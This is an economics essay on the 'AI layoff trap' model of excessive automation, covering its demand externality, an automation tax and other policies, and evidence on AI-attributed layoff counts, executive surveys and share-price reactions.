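Tax rules, high pay and managers' ambitions can lead a company to automate too much even if it has no rivals. Competition may make this worse. Laid-off workers spend less, but most of the lost sales would have gone to other companies, so the company that makes the cuts has little reason to take those losses into account. Economists call this harm to other companies a demand externality. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) built a model in which this externality leads firms to cut so many jobs that both owners and workers lose money.

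### How each firm decides

The model has N identical firms that sell the same product. Each starts with one worker per task and can give any fraction of its tasks, α, to AI. A worker costs w and the AI costs c, so each automated task saves s = w − c. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, so each further task is harder to integrate. Integration costs a firm (k/2) × α² per original worker.

A displaced worker recovers a fraction η of the lost pay, from a new job or from benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the product, and owners spend none of theirs. Each displaced worker therefore reduces the sales of all the firms together by

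ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w.

The firms share sales equally, so the one that lays off the worker loses only ℓ/N. Its profit per original worker changes by

s × α − ℓ × (average α of all firms) − (k/2) × α².

By automating slightly more, a firm saves s, loses ℓ/N in sales and pays an extra k × α for integration. It stops when the saving no longer exceeds the two costs, at

α = (s − ℓ/N) / k.

If the owners of all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss ℓ and choose

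α = (s − ℓ) / k,

or no automation at all if ℓ is larger than s.

Rivals' layoffs don't appear in the first formula because they reduce a firm's sales by the same amount whatever the firm does with its own staff. Automating is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the best choice whatever the others do. This is true even for a firm that foresees the whole outcome.

Suppose AI costs 80% as much as a worker, so that w = 1, c = 0.8 and s = 0.2. Workers spend half their income on the product (λ = 0.5) and recover 30% of lost pay (η = 0.3), so ℓ = 0.35. Let k = 1 and N = 10. Each layoff saves 0.2 but reduces total sales by 0.35, so if the owners decided together, they would automate nothing. But the firm that makes the layoff loses only 0.035 in sales, so every firm automates 16.5% of its tasks. The table shows how one firm's profit changes, as a percentage of its initial wage bill.

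| | The other nine keep their staff | The other nine automate 16.5% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its staff | 0 | −5.2% |
| This firm automates 16.5% | +1.4% | −3.8% |

A firm gains 1.4% by automating in either column, but when all ten firms automate, each ends up 3.8% worse off than if none had. Workers' total income falls by almost 12%.

The trap gets worse with more competitors. A monopolist would automate nothing, two firms would each automate 2.5%, and a very large number of firms would each automate almost 20%. Integration costs matter even more. Without them (k = 0), all ten firms would replace their entire staff and lose 15% of the initial wage bill. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for any real industry.

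### Cheaper and better AI

If AI cost 30% as much as a worker instead of 80%, firms would automate far more, and they would still automate more than is good for their owners.

| | AI costs 80% of pay | AI costs 30% of pay |
|---|---|---|
| Automation that is best for all owners | 0% | 35% |
| Automation that firms choose | 16.5% | 66.5% |
| Owners' profit, compared with no AI | −3.8% | +1.2% |
| Owners' profit, compared with the best level | −3.8% | −5.0% |
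| Workers' total income, compared with no AI | −12% | −47% |

(Profits are again percentages of the initial wage bill.)

The trap is therefore not confined to mediocre AI. But in this example, AI leaves the owners poorer than they would be without it only if it saves between 3.5% and 66.5% of a worker's pay. Below that range no firm automates, and above it the savings outweigh the lost sales.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that the gap between what firms choose and what is best for their owners widens when AI produces more per task than a worker does. Each firm expects to win sales from its rivals by producing more, but when they all do so, their market shares stay the same.

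This finding depends on what counts as a gain. Total spending in the model depends on people's incomes, so if firms produce twice as much, the price halves and their revenue doesn't change. Buyers get twice as many goods for the same money, but the comparison includes only owners' profits, or those profits plus workers' pay, measured in money, so the extra goods don't count as a gain.

The same omission affects the basic result. With AI that costs 80% as much as a worker, the ten firms produce as much after the layoffs as before but have to sell it for less, which saves buyers an amount equal to 5.8% of the initial wage bill. Part of the owners' loss is therefore a gain for their customers, many of whom are workers who have lost pay. Society clearly loses only if firms respond to weak sales by producing less, which the simplest version of the model doesn't allow.

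### Does the spending come back?

Relaxing the seemingly extreme assumption that owners spend nothing on the product changes little. If owners spent half of their profits on it, the same share as workers, each firm would still automate 13.6% of its tasks, compared with 16.5% if owners spent nothing on it.

The money paid for the AI matters more. When AI costs 80% as much as a worker, 80 cents of every dollar of lost pay goes to the AI supplier and only 20 cents to the firm's owners. The model's equation for demand leaves out whatever the supplier's staff, shareholders and contractors then buy. If they spent 44% of the money on the firms' product, sales wouldn't fall and the trap would vanish. If AI cost 30% as much as a worker, spending the same share would replace only about three-eighths of the lost sales. So this spending weakens the trap especially when AI is mediocre, because more of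 the old wage bill goes to the supplier. Some of that income would go abroad or into the savings of rich shareholders, but some would also go to builders and electricians.

Falling prices could also bring sales back. CitriniResearch's memo described a spiral of layoffs with no natural brake. Albrecht replies in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* that prices are the brake, since people buy more when prices fall. The economist Raghuram Rajan argues in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* that much depends on competition among AI suppliers. If a few suppliers can charge high prices, the gains go to them and their investors. If AI is cheap, the firms that use it can cut their own prices and expand, which creates jobs elsewhere. Rajan thinks cheap AI is more likely on current trends.

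But mediocre AI gives firms little room to cut prices. In the example where AI costs 80% of a worker's pay, the total saving after integration costs is only 1.9% of the initial wage bill, so customers would hardly notice even if firms passed all of it on.

Lower wages would make workers cheaper compared with AI, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that this only narrows the gap unless pay falls almost to the cost of AI. With mediocre AI, pay wouldn't have to fall very far. In the example, a cut of about 17% would stop all automation, but workers as a group would then lose 17% of their income, compared with almost 12% if the firms automate.

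### One industry or the whole economy

The size of the trap depends on what the ten firms represent. If they are phone companies, λ = 0.5 is much too high, because most people spend far less than half their income on phone bills. With a more realistic λ of 0.02, each firm would automate 19.9% of its tasks, while the best level for the owners would be 18.6%. The trap would cost them less than 0.01% of the wage bill, so it is usually negligible within a single industry.

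Laid-off phone agents also buy fewer groceries and shoes, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with a single sector understates the problem. But if the sector stands for most of the economy, the profits at stake belong to nearly all the country's business owners, and a fall in their sales is a recession, which governments and central banks usually try to prevent.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model the same externality in a whole economy where workers spend everything they earn, capitalists save much of their income, and wages adjust slowly. In their example, automation raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43%. If the central bank adjusts the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) to maintain full employment, output eventually rises by 10%, and workers are worse off at first but end up better off. If the bank keeps the rate unchanged,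 weak demand reduces output by 7% instead.

If a central bank fully replaced the spending lost to layoffs, layoffs at one firm would no longer reduce total sales at the others, and the externality would disappear for firms as a whole. Some industries might still lose customers while others gained them.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give two reasons to doubt that this would work. Lower interest rates encourage investment and borrowing, but rates can't fall much below zero, and people who have permanently lost income can't make up for it by borrowing. Spending by the rich might not rescue firms that make ordinary consumer goods either, because rich people want only so many of these goods and the firms can't quickly switch to luxuries. Fornaro and Wolf agree about the limit on interest rates. In one of their simulations, the rate reaches zero after the early investment boom has faded, and the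 economy stays depressed.

They also describe how so-so technology makes it harder to keep both inflation and unemployment low. When automation reduces the demand for labour, full employment requires lower real wages. Employers rarely cut wages in dollar terms, so real wages fall mainly through rising prices. Large productivity gains would hold prices down, but so-so technology brings only small ones, so the central bank may have to accept either higher inflation or higher unemployment. Workers would also be worse off in the long run, because mid-quality AI would not raise output enough to make up for their smaller share of it.

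Even the direction of the effect is uncertain in models of the whole economy. Bayraktar (2026), in *The Demand Externality of Automation*, first concluded that firms may automate too much when poor households are heavily exposed and few people own the firms. In the July revision, *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, Bayraktar no longer says whether firms automate more than is efficient. Prices are flexible in this model, so weak demand can't cause a slump, but automation can still lower long-run consumption by reducing workers' income and wearing out old capital faster. Under more favourable assumptions it raises consumption, and Bayraktar's rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between the two outcomes. The result is particularly sensitive to whether AI makes it harder or easier for people to move into skilled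 work.

HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?* reports that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider job losses so far too small for the layoff trap to be detectable. The clearest sign of it would be profits falling across an industry while its firms laid off large numbers of people, because cost-cutting technology normally raises profits.

The paper mentions two early figures for the United States that fit the theory. In the first quarter of 2026, business investment contributed more to growth than consumer spending did, and in March the personal saving rate fell to 3.6%. Both are weak evidence, because an AI investment boom could explain the first without any layoffs, and a lower saving rate means households were spending a larger share of their income.

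### Why a tax might work when other policies don't

In the model, a policy reduces automation only if it changes what a firm gains by automating one more task. A universal basic income doesn't change that gain, because everyone receives it, with or without a job. It raises the firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm lays off a worker, and a laid-off worker still loses just as much pay.

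A tax on profits fails for a similar reason. If the government takes 30% of the profit, the owners keep 70%, and the level of automation that gives the largest profit also gives the largest 70%. (The taxes on equipment and software discussed earlier are different, because they change the cost of the machine itself.)

Retraining and wage insurance help because they raise η and so reduce the sales lost with each layoff. But they remove the problem only if displaced workers recover all their lost pay. With mediocre AI, they can even lead to more automation. If η rises from 0.3 to 0.6 in the example, each firm automates 18% of its tasks instead of 16.5%, because it loses fewer sales with each layoff. Even so, the owners' loss shrinks from 3.8% to 1.6% of the wage bill. Rajan points out that, in practice, officials can't easily tell workers displaced by technology from those laid off because business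 was bad.

Sharing profits with workers would increase sales somewhat, but no firm would do it voluntarily for that reason. With ten firms and workers who spend half their income on the product, each dollar a firm shared would bring that firm only 5 cents in sales. An agreement among the firms to keep their staff would also be fragile, because each could gain 1.4% by breaking it and rivals can't easily see how many tasks a firm has automated.

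Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that the layoff costs other firms:

tax = ℓ × (1 − 1/N).

In the example this is 0.315, or almost a third of a worker's pay. Firms with access to the cheap AI would then automate 35% of their tasks, which is the best level for owners, and firms with the mediocre AI would automate nothing. The government could spend any revenue on retraining, which would raise η and let it lower the tax later.

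The proposed tax is meant for a transition. If AI eventually became so cheap that replacing every worker maximised total profit, there would be no excess automation for the tax to prevent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would then tax profits to pay for a basic income.

The basic-income campaigner Scott Santens, in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, objects that the paper defines basic income as something that can't affect behaviour and then finds that it doesn't. Santens argues that a secure income would help people retrain, start businesses or wait for a better job, all of which would raise η. That is possible, but some people might also work less, which would lower η. Santens cites a study of Alaska's yearly payment to residents, which found no effect on overall employment and slightly more part-time work. This suggests that people wouldn't stop working, but it doesn't show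 that laid-off workers would recover more of their pay. The paper also cautions that its result doesn't cover every kind of basic income.

Unpopular Front's left-wing piece *Marx, Keynes, and AI* compares the trap to Marx's idea that competition forces firms to do things that harm capitalism as a whole. It argues that a tax is too weak a response and that society should decide together how fast to automate. It also cites the economist James Crotty, who argued that firms often invest because they fear what will happen if their rivals invest first. The basic version of the trap does not involve this fear, since a firm would automate just as much if its rivals did nothing.

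### The case against the tax

Any tax on automation faces the difficulty of telling software that replaces workers from software that helps them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax offices could use payroll and purchasing records. These would show that a firm had bought AI and employed fewer people, but not whether the AI was the reason. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also accept that a country acting alone might drive automation abroad, and suggest border charges like those proposed for carbon.

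The right tax rate depends on how much displaced workers spend and what share of their pay they recover (η), and nobody knows either number for AI. If new jobs paid better than the old ones, η would exceed 1 and the formula would give a subsidy instead of a tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past usually suffered large, lasting earnings losses.

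If the government imposes the 0.315 tax when something else, such as lower interest rates, has already replaced all the lost sales, the tax prevents useful automation. With mediocre AI, this mistake costs owners about 2% of the initial wage bill, even if the government returns the revenue to them, whereas the tax would save them 3.8% if the trap were real. With cheap AI, the mistaken tax costs them about 5%, as much as a justified one would save. The case for the tax is therefore stronger when AI is mediocre, though these figures again leave out what buyers gain from lower prices.

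A tax that stops firms from using mediocre AI also raises no money because, as Bayraktar points out, it brings in revenue only from the automation that remains. In the example, no automation remains when AI costs 80% of pay, whereas the tax on cheap AI would raise 11% of the initial wage bill. Santens wants to tax automation to pay for a basic income and let the machines spread as fast as they safely can. That requires AI good enough for firms to keep using it after paying the tax.

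Fornaro and Wolf instead propose employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour. These support workers' spending and reduce employers' costs, so they also help to contain inflation. They don't require anyone to count automated tasks, but the government has to fund them. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, capitalists pay for the subsidies through a fixed tax that doesn't affect their decisions, but most real taxes do.

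Another argument for slowing automation doesn't depend on lost sales. *Inefficient Automation* (2025), by the economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, starts from the fact that displaced workers often need a long time to find good new work and can't borrow much in the meantime. The gains from automation arrive gradually, but these workers lose their pay at once and have to cut their spending sharply. Firms, even those with no competitors, ignore this hardship when they choose how fast to automate, so the argument would hold even if a central bank kept total spending steady. It supports a tax that slows automation while people are changing jobs, as well as lending to them or insuring their wages.

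## Do companies cut jobs because of what AI does or what they expect of it?

American employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). In all of 2025, they named it for 54,836. The numbers come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new jobs. It counts a layoff as AI-attributed if the employer names AI as a reason, whether or not AI now does the work.

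### What the layoff counts include

Challenger, Gray & Christmas collects employers' job-cut announcements each month and sorts the cuts by stated reason. According to its *Challenger Report* (2025), by November 2025 employers had attributed 7,908 of that year's cuts to tariffs and 293,753 to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government. Judging by how the monthly totals add up, Challenger counts each cut under only one reason, even if the company blames both AI and weak sales. The stated reasons are unverified, and some announced cuts never happen.

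The share of announced job cuts attributed to AI rose from 5% in the first eleven months of 2025 to 21% in the same months of 2026. This overstates the growth in cuts attributed to AI, because federal layoffs inflated the 2025 total. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts all announced cuts at 692,510 through November, down from 1,170,821 a year earlier. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, the same number of AI-attributed cuts would have been 12% of it.

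The count also varies widely from month to month. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. May and November together account for more than two-fifths of the year's total. Another figure in circulation, 112,713, covers only January to July, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026).

November's jump may come largely from one company. Procter & Gamble, an Ohio-based maker of household goods, said that month that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, citing AI as one reason. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and Ohio's total rose to 15,790 from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those cuts are Procter & Gamble's and Challenger attributed them to AI, most of the people counted in the month's AI-attributed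 layoffs still have their jobs and may keep them for years.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs's own count reached 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026. Challenger's total since 2023 was about 193,000 at the end of October, within 8% of Goldman's. The similarity is weak confirmation, because both counts depend on what employers choose to announce.

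Either count is small beside ordinary layoffs. American employers laid off or dismissed 1.641 million people in September 2026, according to Milwaukee Sun's *US job openings jump as layoffs fall in September*. AI-attributed cuts averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, or 0.8% of that number, and even the record month of May reached only 2.4%. The comparison is rough, since an announced cut may take years to happen. Challenger also covers little of the labour market. The cuts it counted in 2026, for all reasons, average about 63,000 a month, or one for every 26 layoffs and dismissals. Most job losses are never announced, so AI's 21% share of announced cuts can't be taken as its share of all layoffs.

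The counts also leave out some real effects of AI, such as hiring freezes, vacancies that companies never advertise, and teams that shrink as people quit. Challenger counts technological updates separately from AI, and that category accounted for about 20,000 cuts in the first nine months of 2025, some of which probably involved AI. In June, Goldman estimated that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by about 11,000 jobs a month, more than twice the monthly average of layoffs in Goldman's own count. That estimate comes from a model, so it is also uncertain.

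### What one announcement can mean

Suppose the customer-service company announces that it is cutting 40 of its 100 agents "as part of our move to AI". The announcement could mean four things.

| Reason for the cuts | Who handles the 40 agents' enquiries | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work now | The AI system | Records of the enquiries that the system has resolved |
| The company expects AI to do the work | The other 60 agents, until the system is ready | A launch date after the layoffs |
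| The company needs money for AI | The other agents, or nobody | Savings that go to an AI project elsewhere in the company |
| AI is a pretext | Nobody, because customers are asking less | Enquiries that fell before the company bought any AI |

All four add 40 to Challenger's count. Outsiders rarely see the evidence in the last column, because it is in the company's own records.

A company can also cut jobs for several reasons at once. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically saved automation-related layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). A company might install an AI system in a good year, keep its human agents because managers dislike firing people, and dismiss them when sales fall. Weak sales would determine when the layoffs happened, but the company would leave the posts empty because of AI. If Briggs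 is right, a low count of AI layoffs while the economy is growing is weak evidence that the count will stay low in the next recession.

### What executives report

Surveys let executives answer anonymously, so they have less reason to please investors. The largest survey, reported in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), covered nearly 6,000 senior executives at firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and Macquarie University ran it from November 2025 with identical questions and a representative sample, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*.

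About 70% of the firms surveyed used AI, but more than 90% of executives reported "no impact of AI on own-firm employment over the past three years", and 89% reported no impact on labour productivity (Tangermann, 2026, *90 Percent of Execs Say Oops, AI Didn't Help Productivity*). More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week.

The same executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years. Yotzov and colleagues found that, on average, the executives predicted AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. So they expected to use about half of the productivity gain to produce more and the other half to employ fewer people. Employees, however, predicted that AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

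These answers are already somewhat old. Two-thirds of the AI-attributed job cuts since 2023 came in 2026, mostly after the survey, and the models improved a great deal in the same months. An executive who saw no effect in late 2025 might answer differently now.

Chief financial officers gave a slightly more positive account. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American executives, most of them through a quarterly survey that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. On average, according to *AI Survey Appendix*, the executives credited AI with a 1.8% rise in labour productivity in 2025 and expected a 3.0% rise in 2026. That is more in one year than executives in the four-country survey expected in three. The samples differ, but such a large gap also suggests that executives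 are partly guessing. The researchers asked directly about changes caused by AI. In a summary for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, they present this as an advantage because ordinary company data reflect many other shocks. But executives then have to estimate what would have happened without AI, and few companies run trials that could show this.

Baslandze and colleagues found little sign that AI would reduce total employment in the near term. Larger companies expected to cut staff because of AI, while smaller ones expected to add a few. This helps explain why layoff announcements can be prominent even though most executives report no effect. Announcements come mainly from big companies, while half the firms in this survey had 118 employees or fewer.

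Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan ran the most direct survey on expectations, published in Harvard Business Review in January 2026. In December 2025 they asked 1,006 executives around the world whether they had cut staff because of AI. In anticipation of what AI would do, 39% had made small or moderate cuts, 21% had made large ones, and 29% were hiring fewer people than usual. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had actually put to use.

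It is hard to believe that 60% of companies have cut staff because of AI. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that only 1% of American workers were laid off or dismissed in October 2026, near the historic low. That rate should have been higher if three in five companies had been cutting staff for AI on top of their usual reasons, unless the cuts were tiny. The ten-to-one ratio is probably more reliable than the 60%, because the same executives answered both parts of the question. Some of the disagreement with Yotzov and colleagues may also come from the wording, because an executive who cut jobs to prepare for AI could honestly say that AI had had no impact so far.

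In August 2025, a smaller survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found a similar pattern among firms in the bank's region. Only 1% of service firms had laid anyone off because of AI in the previous six months, but 13% expected to in the next six.

### The evidence for AI washing

AI washing means naming AI as the reason for a cut that was really made for other reasons. The motive is easy to see. An executive who admits to hiring too many people has made a mistake, while one who replaces them with AI appears to be ahead of the competition. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told CFO Brew in November 2026 that some layoff announcements are spin, "the kind of thing investors want to hear". (Whether investors actually reward it is another matter.)

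Technology companies had the most hiring to undo. Meta had about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 and 87,000 in September 2022. It announced its first mass layoff, of 11,000 people, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Interest rates had also risen steeply that year, which made investors less patient with companies that spent heavily on long-term projects. Generative AI can't have caused those cuts, and similar cuts a year or two later may have had the same causes.

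Over-hiring is a weaker explanation for the 2026 cuts. About 2% of American workers quit every month, so a company with too many people in 2022 could have shrunk long ago by not replacing those who left. Technology workers may quit less often when there are few openings, but companies have had four years to shrink this way. The industry still announced 178,450 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 16% more than in the same period of 2025.

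Companies also had wider economic reasons to cut back. ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026) attributes the collapse in hiring in 2025 to high interest rates and uncertainty about trade policy. American employers added 9,700 jobs a month that year, compared with 86,000 a month in 2026. Hiring in finance and insurance weakened as firms adopted AI, but Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab told CFO Brew that it had weakened across the labour market too.

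None of this explains why job cuts attributed to AI more than doubled in 2026 while total announced cuts fell by 41%. AI may have taken over more work, or it may have become a more fashionable explanation. But fashion alone doesn't explain why companies stopped citing AI between August and October. The swings within the year fit better with a few large companies each announcing a big plan.

Amazon's explanations for its job cuts show why a single company statement is weak evidence of the cause. When Amazon cut 14,000 office jobs in October 2025, its announcement described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet. Days later, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the cuts weren't really driven by AI, at least not yet, and blamed layers of management that had built up as the company grew.

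Companies also seem to be more cautious on official forms. New York State requires large employers to report mass layoffs in advance, and since March 2025 its form has asked whether automation is a reason. By early 2026 about 160 companies, including Amazon, had filed notices, and none had ticked the box. This is good evidence that few of them could point to a machine that had taken over the work. It isn't proof of AI washing, because a company that cuts jobs in the hope of automating them later could leave the box blank in good faith. Some companies may also have left it blank to avoid publicity, even if AI did cause their layoffs.

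### Cuts that pay for AI

A company can truthfully attribute job cuts to AI even if no AI system does the dismissed workers' jobs. CFO Brew describes companies that cut staff on one product, regardless of their skills, to free money for another where they plan to use AI more heavily. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that publishes the count, said in April that money for the roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs themselves. According to Paoli (2025), a report from Challenger's firm the previous October had already described companies cutting jobs to lower costs and make room for AI.

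The need to pay for AI can't be much of a motive for job cuts at a typical firm. The median company in the survey of financial officers planned to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, less than the cost of one employee. But the average was $8.3 million, because a few very large companies spend so much. The average company had 2,715 employees. If each employee costs $100,000 a year, it would have to cut 83 jobs, or about 3% of its staff, to pay for $8.3 million of AI. So this motive could explain many cuts at the largest companies, which are also the ones that announce layoffs. Lichtenberg reports that companies worldwide will make over $1 trillion in AI-related capital investments in 2026.

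Cuts of this kind affect workers as a whole differently from automation, because the money is used to employ other people. Goldman estimates that construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than if it had followed the general construction trend since 2022. That is more than all the AI-attributed layoffs in its count. But the jobs last only until the buildings are finished, and a former marketing copywriter can't easily become an electrician.

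### Work that did move to AI

In some cases AI has taken over work that people used to do. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in 2025 that AI agents had replaced a couple of hundred people in human resources, while total employment rose because the company hired more programmers and salespeople. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said it had cut its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 as AI agents took over a large share of customers' enquiries. Salesforce moved some of the displaced staff to other jobs. Customer support is a likely place for this to happen first, because the enquiries are repetitive and a company can count how many the system resolves.

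Both companies sell AI agents to other businesses, so these stories are also advertisements. Freelancers provide better evidence because they have no employer to issue an announcement. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied freelancers on a large online platform in the months after ChatGPT appeared. Writers and others whose work ChatGPT could do got 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less a month, compared with freelancers in less affected fields. The buyers, who had no investors to impress and no pandemic hiring spree to reverse, simply bought less of the work that a chatbot could do. These losses were modest, and ChatGPT was then far less capable than the AI of 2026, but Challenger's count would not have included them.

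Baslandze and colleagues also found from the financial officers' answers that routine clerical jobs were declining and that demand for skilled technical staff was rising in comparison. Again, this looks more like AI doing some of the work than like a pretext, because a company that only wanted to save money would have no particular reason to spare its technical staff, who cost more.

### Which of these the scenario needs

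The layoff counts can't separate the four meanings. The surveys are better at separating what AI has done from what executives expect of it, and the answers in late 2025 pointed to expectations by a wide margin. Surveys are least useful for detecting pretexts, because an executive who has told investors a convenient story may believe it. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, suggests starting any AI project from a specific business problem and measuring the result against the old way of working. Those measurements would also show whether a layoff was due to AI, but companies rarely publish them.

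The mid-quality scenario requires AI to eventually do the work of the people who lose their jobs. Jobs cut with AI as a pretext would have disappeared anyway. Cuts that pay for AI projects reduce employment in one place and raise it in another, and they should become rarer when the investment boom ends.

If the company dismisses 40 of its 100 agents because it expects an AI system to do their work, and the system never works, the other 60 have to answer every enquiry. The company may then rehire, making the displacement temporary. But it may also decide that it can live with long queues, especially if its customers have nowhere else to go. The jobs would then be gone for good, and output would fall, even though no AI had taken over the work. More often, perhaps, the system will answer some of the enquiries, but not well enough that the company would have cut 40 jobs had it known. Companies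 that expect too much of mid-quality AI can therefore displace more people than its performance justifies.

Challenger has counted 214,218 job cuts attributed to AI since 2023. Even if AI really caused all of them, they would amount to only about one in 750 American jobs. In the earlier calculation where firms use AI widely but save little, about 3 million people have to leave office and professional work by 2030, 14 times as many. The executives' forecasts come closer to that figure. If American firms cut employment by 0.7% over three years, the average that Yotzov and colleagues' respondents expected, about 1.1 million jobs would go. Firms could shed all of them through ordinary turnover, without announcing any layoffs.

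## What happens to companies after they cut staff for AI?

Companies that cut staff for AI have gained little on average, but few have lost enough to reverse most of the cuts. The mid-quality scenario depends on how these companies fare, because firms will keep replacing people only if doing so is profitable or seems to be.

### How share prices react

An event study measures how a company's shares move in the days around an announcement, usually after subtracting the overall market's movement. Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues collected hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements made by American public companies over five years. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Ma writes that announcements of AI layoffs became more frequent along with those of AI investment, and that some companies laid people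 off first to free up money for AI. On average, shares hardly moved after the layoffs. The reaction was negative or close to zero in more than half of the cases, so a fair number of companies must have seen a clear rise, offset by falls at others.

The economists Henry Farber and Kevin Hallock studied thousands of ordinary layoff announcements by American companies from 1970 to 1999. They found that share prices fell slightly on average, and that the falls became smaller over the decades.

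*Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reports the bank's finding that shares fell by 2% on average after companies announced layoffs for supposedly healthy reasons such as automation. Goldman's analysts suspected that investors didn't believe the explanation. These companies had slower profit growth than others in their industries, and their debt and interest costs were rising faster.

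A fall in the share price after a layoff doesn't prove that the layoff itself loses money. If investors take the layoff as a sign that sales are weaker than they thought, the shares can fall even though the company is better off with fewer staff.

The news channel CNBC, which followed share prices for longer, counted 23 companies in the S&P 500 that had linked layoffs to AI. By 15 May 2026, the shares of 13 were lower than on the day of the announcement, according to Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026). Those 13 had fallen by about 25% on average. This is weak evidence that the cuts did harm. If each company had an even chance of rising or falling, at least 13 of 23 would fall about a third of the time, and the 25% average leaves out the ten companies whose shares didn't fall. Salesforce was down about 32%, but in early 2026 investors were selling software companies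 in general because they feared that AI would replace the companies' products. The freelance marketplace Fiverr was down 54%, but it isn't in the S&P 500, and it sells the kind of work that chatbots can do.

Some companies' shares rose sharply after they announced layoffs. Ma cites the payments company Block, and Gadget Review's *Tech CEOs Are Using AI as the Perfect Scapegoat for Mass Layoffs* reports a 13% jump at the network-equipment maker Cisco after it announced 4,000 layoffs. It is hard to tell whether layoffs caused such rises, because companies often announce layoffs together with quarterly results, as Block did.

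A broader 2023 study by Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang did find gains, but from AI rather than layoffs. After the release of ChatGPT, shares in companies whose employees did more work that generative AI could affect returned about 0.4% a day more than shares in less exposed companies. Investors apparently expected AI to be worth most to these companies. If the share price already reflects that expectation, a later layoff announcement may do little to raise the price.

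Mediocre AI would hardly move share prices. Suppose a company with a yearly profit of $500 million replaces 1,000 workers, who cost $100,000 each, with AI that costs 6% less. It saves $6 million, or 1.2% of its profit, and a typical share price can move that much on an ordinary day. If the AI cost almost nothing, the saving would be about a fifth of the profit. The average reaction in Ma's study therefore fits so-so technology well. It would also fit excellent AI if investors expected rivals to buy the same system and competition to force companies to pass the savings on to customers.

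### Returns on AI

The consultancy Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, according to Fox News. Angelo (2026), in *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*, reports that 80% of the companies had reduced their workforce and that the cuts did not correlate with a higher return on their AI investment. Only about 70 companies had made no cuts, so the survey could easily have missed a modest difference in returns.

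Many companies have seen no gain from AI that they could turn into savings on staff. In a survey of 4,454 chief executives by the consultancy PwC, 56% reported neither higher revenue nor lower costs from AI, and only 12% reported both, according to People Matters. In October, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, said AI had so far brought no financial payoff to American companies outside technology, according to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026).

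Companies that gain from AI don't usually cut jobs either. Futu reports that EY, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed 500 American executives and found that only 17% of the companies with productivity gains from AI had then cut staff. Most reinvested the gains. Gartner's 80% and EY's 17% are consistent if many companies cut jobs before AI has made them more productive, or for other reasons.

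Executives may also misjudge how much time AI saves, because it seems to save them more than it saves others. People Matters cites a survey of 5,000 office workers by Section, a company that sells AI training. Among executives, 19% said AI saved them more than 12 hours a week, compared with 2% of non-managers. 40% of non-managers said it saved them no time. An executive who saves 12 hours a week can easily believe that a department needs fewer people.

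### Do layoffs make AI less useful?

Ma blames the missing productivity gains partly on the layoffs themselves. The researchers analysed millions of reviews on Glassdoor, where people rate their employers, and found that comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. In a June 2026 interview in the Miami Herald (*As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*), Ma said that job security was the biggest complaint. Employees feared being replaced once they had helped the company use AI efficiently.

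The researchers then compared these views with each company's productivity, calculated from its financial reports. The project covers more than 3,200 firms. Companies whose employees viewed AI more favourably were more productive, but managers' optimism had no clear relationship with productivity. Ma concludes that AI layoffs are self-defeating because they turn the remaining staff against the technology.

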